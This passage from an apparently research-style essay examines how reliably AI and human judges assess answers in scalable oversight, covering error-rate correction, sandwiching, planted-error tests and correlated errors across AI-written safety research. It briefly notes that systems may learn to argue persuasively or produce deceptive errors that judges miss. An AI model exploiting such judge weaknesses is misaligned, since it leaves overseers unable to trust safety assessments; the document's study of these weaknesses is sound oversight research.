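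The denominator is Youden's J. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the measured rates. In the following example, the judge accepts 70 per cent of 10,000 answers, half of which are true, and the developer has measured the judge's two rates on 100 true and 100 false answers. I calculated the intervals with the variance formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026).

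| Sensitivity | False-acceptance rate | J | Estimated true rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 50% | 36–64% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.2 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 75% | 65% | 0.1 | 50% | 0–100% |

In the last row, measuring the false-acceptance rate as 68 per cent instead of 65 would lower the estimate from 50 to 29 per cent, and measuring it as 71 would make the estimate negative. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, because the judge accepts the same share of answers however many are true. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers whose truth is known.

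Having people check 200 of the system's answers directly would have given the developer an interval of about 43 to 57 per cent, narrower than any in the table. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85 per cent to meet it, even in the most favourable case, in which half of the answers are true. None of the seven model judges they tried met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

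Choi and colleagues found a similar result with eight language models that judged one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. In just 6 of 56 pairings, correcting the judge's verdicts would have taken fewer human labels than checking the answers directly, and this was never the case on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 ruled correctly on 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

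The correction is more worthwhile if the developer can reuse the labels, for instance to assess each new version of a system. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike several rival methods, it remains valid when the share of true answers changes, provided the judge's two rates stay the same. Training can change those rates. Suppose half of a system's answers are still true, but it has learned to argue more persuasively, and the judge now accepts 70 per cent of the false ones instead of 50. The judge accepts 80 per cent of all answers, and the formula, using the old rates, gives a true rate of 75 per cent. The developer would wrongly conclude that the system's answers had become more accurate.

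### When nobody has the answers

Wei Dai objects that nobody can measure a judge's error rate without ground truth, and his objection applies to the questions that matter most. We can still learn something about the judge by using several substitutes for ground truth.

| Substitute | Does it test calibration? | Does it test truth-tracking? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that specialists can answer | Yes, where the specialists are right | Yes, where the specialists are right |
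| Questions settled later | Yes, for the kinds of question that get settled | Yes, for the kinds of question that get settled |
| Consistency checks | No, but they can expose miscalibration | No, but they can limit how good the judge could be |
| Planted errors | Only for the test's own mix of sound and flawed work | Yes, for errors like the planted ones, if sound work is included |
| More expensive human review | Only as far as the reviewers are right | Only as far as the reviewers are right |

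Specialists can supply an answer key that the judge doesn't have. In sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, the AI system knows more than the judge but less than the specialists who score the verdicts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that work who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. The reanalysis in *Confirmation Bias* makes this result less encouraging, because the people may have contributed knowledge that newer models already have.

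Sandwiching fully tests the judge on questions within the specialists' competence, but AI systems are beginning to exceed that competence. The best model Recchia and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.94 at telling sound solutions to medical exam questions from flawed ones, compared with 0.55 for a single clinician. The researchers had to combine several clinicians' views to produce the answer key. A judge that does well on questions specialists can answer may do worse on harder ones, just as a correction to its confidence can fail in a new domain.

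If the answer will become known later, the experimenter can record the judge's credence now and score it when the answer arrives. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes avoiding the wait by using completed research whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. This works for model judges until their developers train newer versions on the results, but human judges may have heard the outcome. The approach also covers only questions that events settle. For a claim such as "this system is safe to deploy", the outcome may arrive only after deployment, too late for the test to be useful.

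Consistency checks don't require an answer key. An experimenter can repeat a question, reverse the order of the debaters, or have a consultant argue for a claim in one session and for its negation in another. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so credences over such pairs should average 50 per cent, and a judge that averages 70 per cent is 20 points too high. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of the claims in the pairs, it must accept at least 80 per cent of the false ones, even if it accepts every true one, so its J can't exceed 0.2.

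Passing these checks is not evidence that the judge is right. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, two Claude Opus models changed their verdicts between identical runs in about 1 per cent of cases, but they rejected 22 to 37 per cent of the correct recommendations when the reviews were unlabelled.

An experimenter can test a judge by planting a known error in a piece of work and seeing whether the judge rejects it. The result is meaningless without sound work for comparison, because a judge that rejects everything will catch every planted error. If nobody knows which of the originals are sound, the experimenter can take the rate at which the judge accepts the originals and subtract the rate at which it accepts the altered versions. The difference is a lower limit on the judge's J for planted errors, as long as the judge accepts naturally flawed work no more often than sound work.

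It also helps to ask the judge what the error is, because a judge that rejects work without finding the real flaw may be relying on a cue that later systems can learn to avoid. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at recognising flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions but worse at identifying the flaw. When an argument reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reason, the best model identified the flaw 40 per cent of the time and human experts 26 per cent. Disagreement between the experts may partly explain these low scores.

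Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors they planted may not resemble those of deceptive models or models trained in debate. Such models would tend to produce errors that judges miss, which may include errors that no experimenter has thought of.

Another way to assess a judge is to compare its answers with those of reviewers who have more time, expertise or help. Collot and colleagues stress that agreement with these reviewers isn't the same as accuracy. The rate of agreement can be lower or higher than the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of two-answer questions and the reviewers are right on 90 per cent. They will agree 74 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 90 per cent of the time if the judge makes every mistake the reviewers make, plus others of its own.

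Since review is expensive, the choice of verdicts to check also matters. Reviewing only the least confident verdicts would miss confident mistakes. Choi and colleagues instead divided a model's answers into bands by confidence, drew a random sample from each, and weighted each band's results by its size. In simulations with 200 checked answers, their estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy had a typical error of 2.5 points when each band's sample was proportional to its size, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, but the checked answers must be marked correctly.

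### When verdicts share an error

A safety argument usually combines many verdicts, and a judge's record on individual verdicts doesn't show how its errors combine. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, argues that the combined errors could produce compelling but badly overconfident safety assessments, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

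The paper describes a scenario in which AI agents write ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers' errors are independent, together they make the danger look very small. But the papers might all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong. The agents may also share weights and training data, and the people reviewing the papers may share biases. Errors can be dependent across a set of papers even when no two papers' errors are correlated, so checking the papers in pairs isn't enough.

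Suppose ten verdicts support the same conclusion, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the odds start even. If the verdicts are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply to 4¹⁰, giving odds of about a million to one. If they share one error source, so that all ten are right or all ten are wrong, the other nine add nothing and the odds are only 4 to 1, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that the conclusion is false. Each verdict could be perfectly calibrated on its own in both cases.

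Even a small chance of a shared error removes most of the apparent certainty. Suppose each verdict has judge B's rates, 80 per cent for true claims and 20 per cent for false ones, and the verdicts are independent except for a 1 per cent chance that some common flaw makes the judge accept all ten times regardless of the truth. The likelihood ratio of ten acceptances is

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2¹⁰) = 11.6,

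so the odds are about 12 to 1. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the common flaw, and further verdicts from the same judge can't reduce it.

Ignoring shared errors can make an assessment underconfident as well as overconfident. In the safety case that needs five claims to be true, each with an 80 per cent chance, treating the claims as independent gives a 33 per cent chance that all five hold. If their errors were completely shared, the chance would be 80 per cent. An assessment risks overconfidence when it counts several verdicts as separate evidence for one conclusion, as in the example of the ten papers.

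*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain and correlated findings, though it doesn't measure how strongly the errors in AI-written research are correlated. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but the assessment would depend on who chose the papers. The paper suggests borrowing methods from forecasting and engineering safety cases, such as Bayesian networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another.

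With an answer key, a developer can measure shared errors directly by collecting all ten verdicts on each of a set of false claims and counting how often all ten accept. Two judges that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time should both be wrong on 4 per cent of claims if their errors are independent, so a figure near 20 per cent would show that they make almost the same mistakes. But a test of realistic size can't support odds of a million to one. If the ten verdicts never all accepted a false claim in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent limit. With judge B's rates, the test would then show only that the likelihood ratio for ten acceptances is at least about 11.
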